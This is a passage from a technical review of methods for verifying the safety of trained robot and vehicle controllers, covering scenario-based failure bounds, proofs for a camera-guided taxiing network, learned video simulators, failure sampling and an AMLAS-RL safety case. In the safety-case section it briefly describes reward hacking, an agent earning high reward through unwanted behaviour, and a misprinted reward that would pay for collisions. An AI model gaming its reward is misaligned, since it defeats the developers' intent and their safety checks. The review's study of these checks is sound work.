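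A developer who only wants an upper bound on the failure rate does not need the certificates. In the optimisation problem as printed, whether a run is unsafe does not depend on the certificate, so the developer can count the unsafe runs and apply the theorem with one parameter. With 129 unsafe runs in 1,000, the bound is about 0.165. Fitting a certificate in an eight-dimensional latent space to the same runs would raise it to 0.24.

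### Whether the sampled runs resemble deployment

These limits apply only to runs like the sampled ones. For example, the 2022 study *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verifying Safety-Critical Systems* verified the simulator of the Robotarium, a laboratory for experiments with small robots, but then found counterexamples on the real hardware.

*SPoRt* (2025) points out that the scenario approach traditionally needs independent samples from one distribution, but every update to a policy changes the distribution of its runs. The bounds for the first Ant policy therefore do not apply to the second, and the developer has to sample new runs after the further training. Those runs should start from the original distribution of starting states. If they started from the states selected for extra training, the two sets of bounds would describe different conditions and could not be compared fairly.

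### Whether a linear certificate is enough

A linear certificate divides the latent space with a flat boundary. Suppose one latent number is the robot's distance from the centre of a corridor, negative to the left and positive to the right. The robot is safe in the middle and unsafe near either wall, but a linear function of that number can exclude the states near only one wall. An encoder could arrange the states so that a flat boundary separates the safe ones from the unsafe ones, but a variational autoencoder is trained to reproduce images, which does not require that arrangement.

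Singh and Easwaran had a task with this same structure, in which a cart was unsafe if it moved too far left or right and the certificate had two parameters. States inside the certificate's region were not always safe. For their better-trained policies, they counted 783 unsafe states inside the region on the cart task, 2,431 on a navigation task and 9,433 on a task with a car on a hill.

Linear certificates can also violate the assumption that the strict region lies inside the lenient one. Over the whole latent space, one half-space can contain another only if their boundaries are parallel, and the published algorithm does not ensure that they are. If the boundaries cross, the strict region includes states that the lenient region leaves out.

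According to Xue and colleagues, the theorem holds only if the optimisation problem is convex (roughly, it has no separate local optima) and has a unique solution that violates all the discarded constraints. Although a linear function is convex, the problem that Prashant and Easwaran solve is not, because it considers only transitions from states inside the region, and the region moves as the parameters change. The problem also has a trivial answer. If all the weights are zero and b is positive, B is positive everywhere, the region includes every state, and increasing b improves the score without limit. A procedure that stops early may still find a useful boundary, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

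Xue and colleagues avoid these difficulties by fixing the certificate first and then solving a problem with one free variable. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) instead use a version of the scenario approach that does not require convexity.

### Whether the decoded states are realistic

An image of a tilted pole does not show how fast the pole is falling. An expert who places the agent in a decoded CartPole scene has to choose a speed, and that speed may determine whether the agent can recover. A decoder can also blur or omit small objects, as the image generators for Atari games did with bullets.

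These problems matter less when the agent trains from recorded starting states, because those states are certainly possible. But the generative model then contributes less than the paper suggests, because the decoded images only help select which recorded states to reuse, and the agent never trains inside a generated scene. The algorithm also looks for the decoded images among the recorded states. Two images almost never match pixel for pixel, so in practice the algorithm has to accept similar images as matches, and the result depends on how similar they must be.

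To check whether the decoded states are realistic, a developer could run the agent from them in a simulator and compare its failure rate with its rate from similar recorded states.

### What the certificates could explain

Prashant and Easwaran say that certificates in the latent space can reveal the characteristics of safe and unsafe situations. A developer could test this by starting from the encoding of a safe scene, moving it in small steps across the boundary and decoding each point. If the decoded pictures showed the robot getting closer to a pillar, that would suggest the certificate responds to closeness to pillars. The paper shows no such pictures, and no one has tested whether they would help people.

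Even good pictures would show only which situations tend to come before a failure, not what would change the agent's action. The certificate depends on the states the agent visited and whether each run was safe, not on how the policy chose its actions.

The certificate's weights are also hard to interpret. A weight of 0.8 on the fifth latent number means nothing to an engineer unless that number corresponds to something recognisable, such as the pole's angle, and a variational autoencoder does not guarantee this. A developer could still measure whether the explanation is faithful by starting the agent many times on both sides of the boundary and checking whether it fails more often on the unsafe side.

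### Other probabilistic certificates

Certificates from different methods can report similar numbers but bound different quantities. Singh and Easwaran bound the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a threshold. With 10,000 runs and 99.999% confidence, they found that a well-trained navigation policy stayed within the threshold with probability at least 0.997, compared with 0.333 for a policy trained for a fifth as long. The results changed little after about 5,000 runs. They apply the one-parameter formula to certificates with two and five parameters, which makes the bounds slightly too low. With five parameters and four violations in 10,000 runs, the full theorem gives a bound about 10% higher.

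Xue and colleagues bound the share of starting states from which the system is safe. Because they know the equations of motion, they can make sure that every state meets the condition that runs never leave the region, and they sample only the starting states. For a system of two water tanks, 10,000 samples without a violation gave an upper limit of 0.003 on the probability of failure, with δ equal to one in a trillion. A solver then confirmed that the certificate held for every starting state, so the true probability of failure in that model was zero. Their guarantee is much stronger than one based on runs alone because it covers unlimited time, but it requires the equations.

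Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, also work from a model. They group all the states that a neural policy can reach into a simpler model, and refine the groups when the result is too coarse. Unlike a graph built from recorded runs, the simpler model includes transitions even if they never occurred in testing.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) optimises a robot policy on a limited set of scenarios, then tests it on random samples from the full range. If the policy fails in a scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set, improves the policy and restarts the test from scratch, so that the runs that exposed the failure don't count as evidence for the improved policy.

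## Generative models in place of cameras and test environments

Prashant and Easwaran's autoencoder helped them choose starting states, but their agent still trained and ran in an ordinary simulator. A generative model can replace the camera, which lets software prove properties of an agent that works from images. It can also replace the whole test environment. The resulting proofs and failure rates apply to generated images, so they hold in the real world only to the extent that those images match real ones.

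### Steering an aircraft by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

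Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a smaller network for the same task in a flight simulator. They used supervised learning on images labelled with the correct position and heading, rather than reinforcement learning. The proof still applies because it treats the network as a fixed function. In 400 simulated runs, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

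To prove that the aircraft always stays on the runway, an analyst has to specify every image the camera could produce. The controller receives only 8 × 16 grey pixels, but nobody can write down which combinations of 128 brightness values look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore replaced the camera with a generator:

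1. They trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Its generator draws an image for a given position and heading. Two latent variables account for other differences between images, such as whether a painted dash is in view.
2. They trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because most verification tools cannot handle the original type.
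3. They connected this network's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes four numbers (position, heading and the two latent variables), and its output determines the steering angle.
4. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a solver computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any image from that cell could cause.
5. They used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next, then worked backwards from the cells that lie off the runway.

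The equations of motion are

new p = p + v × Δt × sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L) × Δt × tan φ

where p is the distance from the centreline, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed (5 metres per second), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt the length of a step.

The edges of the runway are 10 metres from the centreline. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. The computed ranges may include runs that cannot happen, so the analysis did not show an actual failure from these cells. Katz and colleagues still think the aircraft probably leaves the runway from there. If it is half a metre from the edge and points 10° outwards, it has less than 0.6 seconds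 to turn.

They also proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof does not rule out that an aircraft starting right beside the runway's edge crosses it on the way.

### Whether the generator covers the real images

The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. To check how much the proofs leave out, Katz and colleagues took each training image and used a solver to find the closest image the generator could produce for the same position and heading. They measured closeness by the Euclidean distance between pixel values, where changing one pixel from white to black is a distance of 1.

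The check found one bad version of the generator, which had learned to draw only the gaps between the painted dashes and produced images much further from the real ones. For the version used in the proofs, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

But a small distance between a generated image and a real one does not guarantee that the controller will respond to both in the same way. Julian and colleagues searched for slight changes to the images that would steer the aircraft off the taxiway. They succeeded by changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a different change for each of 26 images in a row. Over 128 pixels, that is a distance of at most 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. A generator could therefore come within 0.32 of every real image and still miss differences that send the aircraft off the taxiway.

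The check also used the generator's training images. It provides no evidence about fog, night or another runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

### Later proofs, including one for a trained agent

Katz and colleagues compute the range of steering angles for a cell separately from the range of positions, so their analysis includes combinations that never occur, such as an aircraft on the far left of the cell steering as if it were on the far right. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) keep position and steering linked and analyse several steps at once. With the earlier method, the computed region where the aircraft might end up is 175% larger.

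*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also applies the approach to a car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning decides how hard to brake. The earlier method could not prove any starting condition safe, but a combination of five kinds of analysis settled every case. The table shows the results for 10,000 cells, each a small range of distances and speeds.

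| Image generator | Method | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Adversarial network, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

These failures are real within the model, because the software found a run that ends badly. About 35% of the cells contain such a run. The cells cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s². No controller could stop in time from about 32% of these starting conditions, so the 35% figure does not show that the agent brakes badly.

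The complete result in the second row is for the less realistic generator, a greyscale adversarial network. It scored 0.449 on a measure of how well images keep the structure of a scene, where 1 is a perfect match, while the colour world model scored 0.823. The proof for the world model is incomplete, mainly because Akinwande and colleagues have not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. They also replaced the benchmark's distance-estimating network with a simpler one that is easier to verify but has more than twice the average error. As with a decision tree copied from a network, the proof applies only if the developer deploys the simpler network.

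Their world model makes the guarantee easier to understand. Each of its latent variables stands for a physical quantity, such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of conditions. Without that link, a proof for "latent values between −0.8 and 0.8" does not correspond to any clear set of conditions. But no formal guarantee connects either generator to a real camera, and Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested theirs only on simulated images.

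Each of these results is either a proof or a failure, without a probability. For TaxiNet, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses data to estimate the probability of each kind of network error, with confidence intervals, and then uses these probabilities to analyse the whole run. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) refines this by estimating the probabilities separately for bright and dark conditions.

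Suppose that the network misreads one image in ten in the dark and none in bright light, that half of all runs take place in the dark, and that two misreadings in a row are dangerous. Pooling the data gives an error rate of 0.05 and a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025 that two given consecutive images are both misread. The correct probability is 0.005, the average of 0.1² = 0.01 for dark runs and 0 for bright runs, because the lighting stays the same throughout a run.

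### Testing robots inside a video model

A learned simulator replaces the test environment as well as the camera. It predicts what the agent will observe after each action, so the agent can complete a whole run inside it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. The model takes an image of the scene and a planned sequence of robot positions, and generates the video that the robot's four cameras would record. The policy chooses its next movements based on these frames, and the process repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

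The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. It tested eight versions of a policy that had learned mainly from human demonstrations. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, then built real scenes to match. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object to pick up would reduce success the most, a changed background less, and extra toys on the table the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only four types of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation that high about 7% of the time.

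Predicted success rates can also be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If a simulator predicts success rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for three policies and the real rates are 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is 1. The simulator would be useful for choosing the best policy, but its predicted rates could not support a safety claim about that policy.

The tests most relevant to safety used scenes with hazards. In one, the simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. The team does not report how many predicted hazards failed to occur in reality, or how many real hazards the simulator missed.

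The videos also contained errors. In one, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Contact with small objects was especially hard to simulate, and the team has not yet generated consistent videos of a minute or longer.

Other learned simulators have different errors. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high instead of too low, even though the researchers drew the starting scenes from the simulator's own training distribution. *BWM* (2026) compares six learned simulators on five policies and reports correlations with a conventional simulator from 0.483 to 0.986. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely matches a real-world ranking of eight policies, and the agreement improves with more trials.

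### A driving example

Road tests are expensive and include few dangerous events, which is the main reason *ZYT-World* (2026) gives for testing driving policies in a learned simulator. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses its simulator to rank six versions of a driving policy on hazardous lane changes and late braking, and reports that both rankings matched those from road tests, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84.

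The negative correlations are puzzling, because matching rankings would give positive ones if both tests had counted the same events. One test may have counted dangerous events while the other gave higher scores for safer driving, but the developers do not explain this. They also made the comparison themselves, and a correct ranking of six versions does not establish how often any of them would make a hazardous lane change.

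### Generating likely failures

A learned simulator generates what the agent observes. A generative model can also produce the disturbances that make an agent fail, such as sensor errors, for use in a conventional simulator. Many search methods settle on a single type of failure. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to generate the full range of failures, each about as often as it would occur among real failures. Their method, DiFS, works as follows:

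1. It draws thousands of disturbance sequences from their ordinary distribution, runs the simulator on each, and records how close the system came to failing.
2. It sets a threshold that separates the worst runs, typically the worst half, from the rest.
3. It trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances that lead to a requested closeness to failure.
4. It requests disturbances between the current threshold and actual failure, runs them, tightens the threshold and trains the model again. It stops when the threshold reaches actual failure.

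In Lunar Lander, the disturbances are errors in the craft's observed position and tilt. A controller missed the landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs. Delecki and colleagues needed two billion ordinary simulations to collect 1,000 failures for comparison. The table shows how three methods performed with 100,000 simulations each.

| Method | Generated runs that fail | Known failures with a similar generated run |
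|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | – |

Adaptive stress testing, which Julian and colleagues used on the taxiing network, produced the most failures, but nearly all of them were alike. A developer who fixed only those would leave most of the problem unfixed.

The generated failures can also help explain why a system fails. Delecki and colleagues found two groups of disturbances for Lunar Lander. These seemed to correspond to constant errors in the observed position and tilt, which make the craft drift. An engineer could respond by adding a second sensor.

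The 67% is separate from the controller's failure rate, which the researchers calculated as about 0.00000056 from the two billion ordinary runs. Importance sampling could estimate this rate from far fewer runs, but only if the diffusion model can supply the probability of each sequence it generates. The researchers mention this possibility but do not test it. Four of their five test problems had hand-designed controllers and the fifth was a simple mathematical example with no controller, so none involved a trained agent. But DiFS needs only a simulator, so it would work the same way on a trained agent.

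### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A developer who has a cheap simulator and can afford a few real trials can use the trials to measure the simulator's bias and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of this idea SureSim. They simulate n + N situations, choose n of them at random, and repeat those on the real robot. The estimate is

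(1/(n + N)) × Σ fᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the simulated result in situation i and Yᵢ is the real one. The first sum covers all the simulated runs, and the second covers only the n pairs.

Suppose the pillar-avoiding robot crashes in 30 of 1,000 simulated runs, a rate of 0.03. The developer repeats 50 of these runs in a real room. The real robot crashes in three of them, while the simulated robot crashed in one. The simulator's rate is therefore too low by (3 − 1)/50 = 0.04, and the corrected estimate is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

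How much the simulator helps depends on whether it predicts the right crashes. With the 50 real runs alone, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) would be 0.034. Adding the simulator lowers it to about 0.028 if the simulated crash was in one of the three situations where the real robot also crashed, but raises it to about 0.040 if the real robot did not crash in that situation. In the latter case, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

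Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a real robot arm that picked up toys and kitchen items. They used 60 real trials per estimate and a conventional physics simulator, and scored partial as well as complete success.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
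| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

For the single-task policy, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The guarantee assumes that all situations come from one distribution. In the experiments, the extra simulated objects and the 120 real ones came from different collections, so this assumption may not hold exactly.

Such corrections do little for rare failures. If the real and simulated results agree in all 50 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 6% of runs, at 95% confidence. To bring this limit below 0.3%, the developer needs about 1,000 pairs without a disagreement. But if the real robot never crashes in those 1,000 runs, they support an upper limit of 0.3% on its crash rate without any simulation.

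### How model error enters the claim

Without real trials, a developer has to rely on an upper limit for the simulator's error. One measure of this error is total variation, the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. If the robot's wheels slip with probability 0.010 in the simulator and 0.011 on the real floor, and the simulator is otherwise perfect, the total variation for that step is 0.001.

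Suppose that the total variation is at most η for every state and action. A real run and a simulated run that start in the same state can then share their random draws in such a way that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − η. As long as the two runs match, the agent receives the same input and takes the same action in both. The probability that they still match after H steps is therefore at least (1 − η)^H. Runs that match throughout have the same outcome, so the failure probabilities can differ only through runs that separate:

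|P(real failure) − P(simulated failure)| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^H ≤ Hη

With η = 0.001 and H = 200, Hη is 0.2, and the more exact expression gives 0.18. If 1,000 simulated runs without a failure support a limit of 0.003, adding Hη gives a limit of about 0.2 for the real robot. Another million simulated runs would reduce the 0.003 but not Hη.

The real error may be much smaller, because many prediction errors cancel out or have no effect on safety, but it can be this large. If the real floor has a 0.001 chance at every step of sending the robot into a pillar, and the simulator leaves this out, a robot that never fails in simulation will crash in 18% of real runs.

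To keep the model error over 200 steps at or below 0.003, η must be at most 0.000015. Confirming with 95% confidence that even a single type of error is that rare would take about 200,000 comparisons without an error. Those comparisons would also have to come from the situations the agent meets, since an average over the simulator's training data could hide large errors in rare states.

Comparing the agent's decisions on real and generated images is more useful than comparing the images pixel by pixel, which is too strict because a slight blur can make the total variation close to 1 without affecting the agent. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a driving policy made the same choice between going and stopping on real and simulator-produced versions of 99.0% of frames. Its planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres. These figures do not measure total variation,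 but even a 1% disagreement rate adds up over repeated decisions. The policy makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, or about 112 times a minute. If the disagreements were independent, the chance of at least one in a minute of driving would be about 68%.

The taxiing proof has a similar limit, since it covers a run only if the generator could have produced every image in it. If the generator could not produce one in 1,000 real images, up to 1.6% of 16-second runs, at one image per second, are not covered.

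### Rare and dangerous situations

The strongest reason to use a learned simulator is that it can reproduce situations too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a robot reaching towards a person's hand. It can also change a familiar scene, for example by moving the pillars in generated images of the robot's room. This could reveal that the robot has memorised their positions, without the owner having to move the real ones.

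The main objection is that a learned simulator has the least data about dangerous situations. If the pillar-avoiding robot rarely crashed in the recordings, the simulator has few examples of contact with a pillar and might show the robot gliding past. The Gemini Robotics Team's difficulties with contact and small objects suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Real trials cannot easily correct it, because they would have to include the situations that the developer wanted to avoid.

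This objection matters much less when the developer is looking for failures than when estimating how often they happen. The team needed only one real test with props to confirm its discovery that the robot would close a laptop on a pair of scissors, however inaccurate the simulator was elsewhere. A developer cannot confirm a low failure rate this way, because the simulator may have shown safe runs where the real system would crash, and the developer would have no reason to examine those runs.

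Developers can reduce the problem by collecting safe examples of contact, such as recordings of the robot bumping into foam pillars at low speed. They could add most of the recordings to the training data and use the rest to test whether the simulator predicts the collisions. This would still leave faster crashes and harder pillars untested.

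## Putting the evidence into a safety case: a simulated wheeled vehicle

A defensible failure probability of 0.003 is not enough to decide whether to deploy the robot. Engineers also have to show that the safety property covers the harm that matters, that the tests resemble the robot's real work, and that three failures in 1,000 runs are few enough. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

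Test conditions can greatly change a measured success rate. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, report that a trained drone succeeded in 100% of runs under baseline conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. The 100% figure was accurate, but it would not have helped anyone flying the drone at a windy site. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95%.

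### A method in six stages

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* is a method for building a safety case while developing a machine learning component. It suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning, as AMLAS-RL. Each of AMLAS-RL's six stages produces an argument with supporting evidence, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails.

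The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random in each run. The zones stand for anything that could damage the goods over time, such as radiation. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. Its policy receives 48 range-sensor readings and sets the speed of each wheel.

### Stages 1 and 2: the requirements

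The claim in Stage 1 is that the safety requirements given to the agent cover the hazards of the whole system. The evidence comes from knowledge of the task and from a HAZOP, a structured exercise in which engineers ask how each part of a system could depart from its intended behaviour. Imrie and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches the goal with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
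- SR2: it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1 per mission.

A missing hazard or an unjustified limit would defeat the claim. The HAZOP supports the limit of 20 steps, because longer exposure puts the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter because retrieving a damaged vehicle endangers staff, but Imrie and colleagues do not explain why a collision probability of 0.1 per mission is low enough. At that rate, a vehicle that makes ten missions a day has a 65% chance of at least one collision on any given day. The requirements also do not cover the risk to staff who have to fetch an undamaged vehicle that has run out of energy inside an unsafe zone.

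In Stage 2, engineers translate the system's requirements into ones they can use to train and test the agent. Here the agent controls the whole vehicle, so the three requirements carry over unchanged. An agent that controlled only the steering would need more specific requirements.

This stage fails if the tests don't measure what the requirement limits, as happens with SR2. SR2 limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the later tests report only an average. If the vehicle spent no time in the zones on half the missions and 31 steps there on the other half, the average would be 15.5 steps, but half the missions would break the limit. An average of 15.5 guarantees only that no more than 74% of missions broke the limit.

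### Stages 3 and 4: the training conditions and the agent

Stage 3 concerns whether training and testing cover the conditions of use. In supervised learning, the evidence is a dataset that is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data as it acts, so Imrie and colleagues apply these four standards to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the places where the vehicle will operate and give the agent the same kind of input it will receive there. The training plan must make the agent explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

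A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so they cannot tune the agent to the final tests. The main threat to the claim is a gap between simulation and reality. Imrie and colleagues state that their simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is reasonable only because the vehicle itself is simulated. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, for which the same statement would need much more evidence.

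In Stage 4, the developers train the agent, record their design choices and claim that the agent meets the requirements in their own tests. The agent is rewarded for progress towards the goal, with intended penalties of 10 for a collision and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone. The claim would fail if the agent had learned to earn a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking.

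The published reward formula would encourage collisions. It subtracts costs that are already negative, so a collision would add 10 to the agent's reward. This is probably a misprint, because successes rose much faster than collisions during training, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to check the code.

### Stage 5: the test results

The verification team claims that the finished agent meets the requirements in tests the developers have not seen. It ran 500 missions with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 runs to estimate a Markov chain, which it analysed with a model checker.

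| Test | Runs | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Random positions | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |
| Requirement | – | At least 60% | At most 20 on each mission | At most 10% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the agent complies in general but fails SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle. They advise going back to Stage 3 to reconsider the training and test plans. The targeted test found a weakness that didn't show in the overall average.

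They give no confidence intervals, which matter for SR1. At 95% confidence, the 5,000 runs show only that the success rate is at least about 59.3%. Showing that it is at least 60% would take about 40,000 runs with the same result. The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, since an agent with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score 57.6% or lower in 250 runs about one time in four. The evidence on collisions is stronger. With 27 collisions in 500 random missions, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 7.4%, below the 10% that SR3 allows. For starts near the obstacle, however, the upper limit is about 11%, so those runs do not establish SR3.

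The conclusion also depends on how often the vehicle will start near the obstacle. If the two measured success rates were exact, the combined rate would fall below 60% if more than a quarter of missions started there.

The model checking adds less than it seems to, because a chain estimated from recorded runs and started from the same mix of situations reproduces the share of those runs that reached the goal. The 60.4% is therefore little more than the success rate counted over the 5,000 runs. The chain could still be used for other estimates, for example of how the risk of collision changes with distance from the obstacle. But its states leave out the distance to the goal, so the same state can describe a vehicle about to arrive and one with far to go.

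The published formulas for the model checker also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, they require a collision probability of at least 0.6. The reported results make sense only if the team used the correct codes, so this is probably another misprint.

### Stage 6: the whole system

The last claim is that the agent remains safe as part of the complete delivery system. The evidence would be tests of whole deliveries and a log of the events leading up to each error. Because the agent failed Stage 5, Imrie and colleagues only describe what this stage would involve. In their example, a vehicle that has learned always to drive in reverse could meet all three requirements and still damage the goods, depending on how it carries them. If the log showed dangerous actions, the developers could add a post-shield to replace them.

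### Where explanations could help

Imrie and colleagues cite the difficulty of explaining agents as a motivation for their work but use no explanation method. The error log comes closest, because developers could use it to find the action that led to a crash. Explanations could contribute to the safety case in three places.

They could help check whether the requirements describe the real hazard. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The AI Clinician is an agent that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, one of which was giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid. Doctors had done this in 53.7% of the recorded cases of low blood pressure.

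The researchers trained models to predict when doctors would make such decisions, then used SHAP to rank patient features by their influence on the predictions. The untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so the doctors may have tolerated the low blood pressure deliberately. In that case, the requirement counts some reasonable decisions as hazards. After Festor and colleagues retrained the agent with a penalty for all four hazards, it recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. It made hazardous recommendations at 1.9% of decision points, compared with 2.2% for doctors. Whether retraining made the agent safer depends partly on whether the hazards are defined correctly.

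Explanations could also help diagnose failed tests. In the vehicle's random-position tests, about 34% of missions ended with neither an arrival nor a collision, presumably because the vehicle ran out of energy. Successful missions in the developers' test took only 89 steps on average, which suggests that the vehicle had plenty of time in many of the failed missions. A graph of the agent's behaviour might show where it gets stuck.

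Near the obstacle, the vehicle may be entering unsafe zones to avoid a collision. With the intended penalties, reducing the risk of collision by one percentage point offsets the penalty for one extra step in a zone. Reward decomposition could show whether the agent makes this trade-off. The team could then test the explanation by moving the obstacle far away, changing nothing else, and rerunning the same missions. If the time in unsafe zones did not fall, the explanation would be wrong.

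There is less support for the third use, helping operators catch mistakes. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients shown on a computer. Seeing the AI Clinician's advice shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and by a similar 85 when the advice came with a ranking of the patient features behind it. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice.

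That experiment measured influence, not whether doctors made safer decisions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* addresses safety more directly, using a physical simulation of intensive care. Doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they did not stop every unsafe one. They also looked more at unsafe recommendations, but paid no more attention to the accompanying explanations. A safety case that relies on a person reading an explanation and stepping in therefore needs evidence that people do so.

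### Whether an explanation counts as evidence

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations can provide safety evidence throughout a system's development and use. Their example is a classifier that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator, not a reinforcement learning agent. Such a system has no complete specification to test against, so it helps to check whether the model relies on features that make medical sense. They include explanations in a worked safety argument but conclude that explanations cannot establish safety without other evidence.

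Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to explaining an opaque model after the fact, because that model still makes the decision and the explanation may reveal little about how. They call the result "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*). Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, similarly argue that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients.

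According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit systems and find their flaws, which is also much of what Jia and colleagues want from them. The two positions differ mostly on reassuring explanations. If an explanation suggests that the vehicle ignores its obstacle sensors, the developers can confirm the fault by experiment, and the explanation was useful even if it was only partly faithful. If it suggests that the vehicle uses its sensors sensibly, nobody has an obvious reason to investigate further. A reviewer should therefore give a reassuring explanation no weight until someone has tested a prediction based on it.

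### Two other approaches

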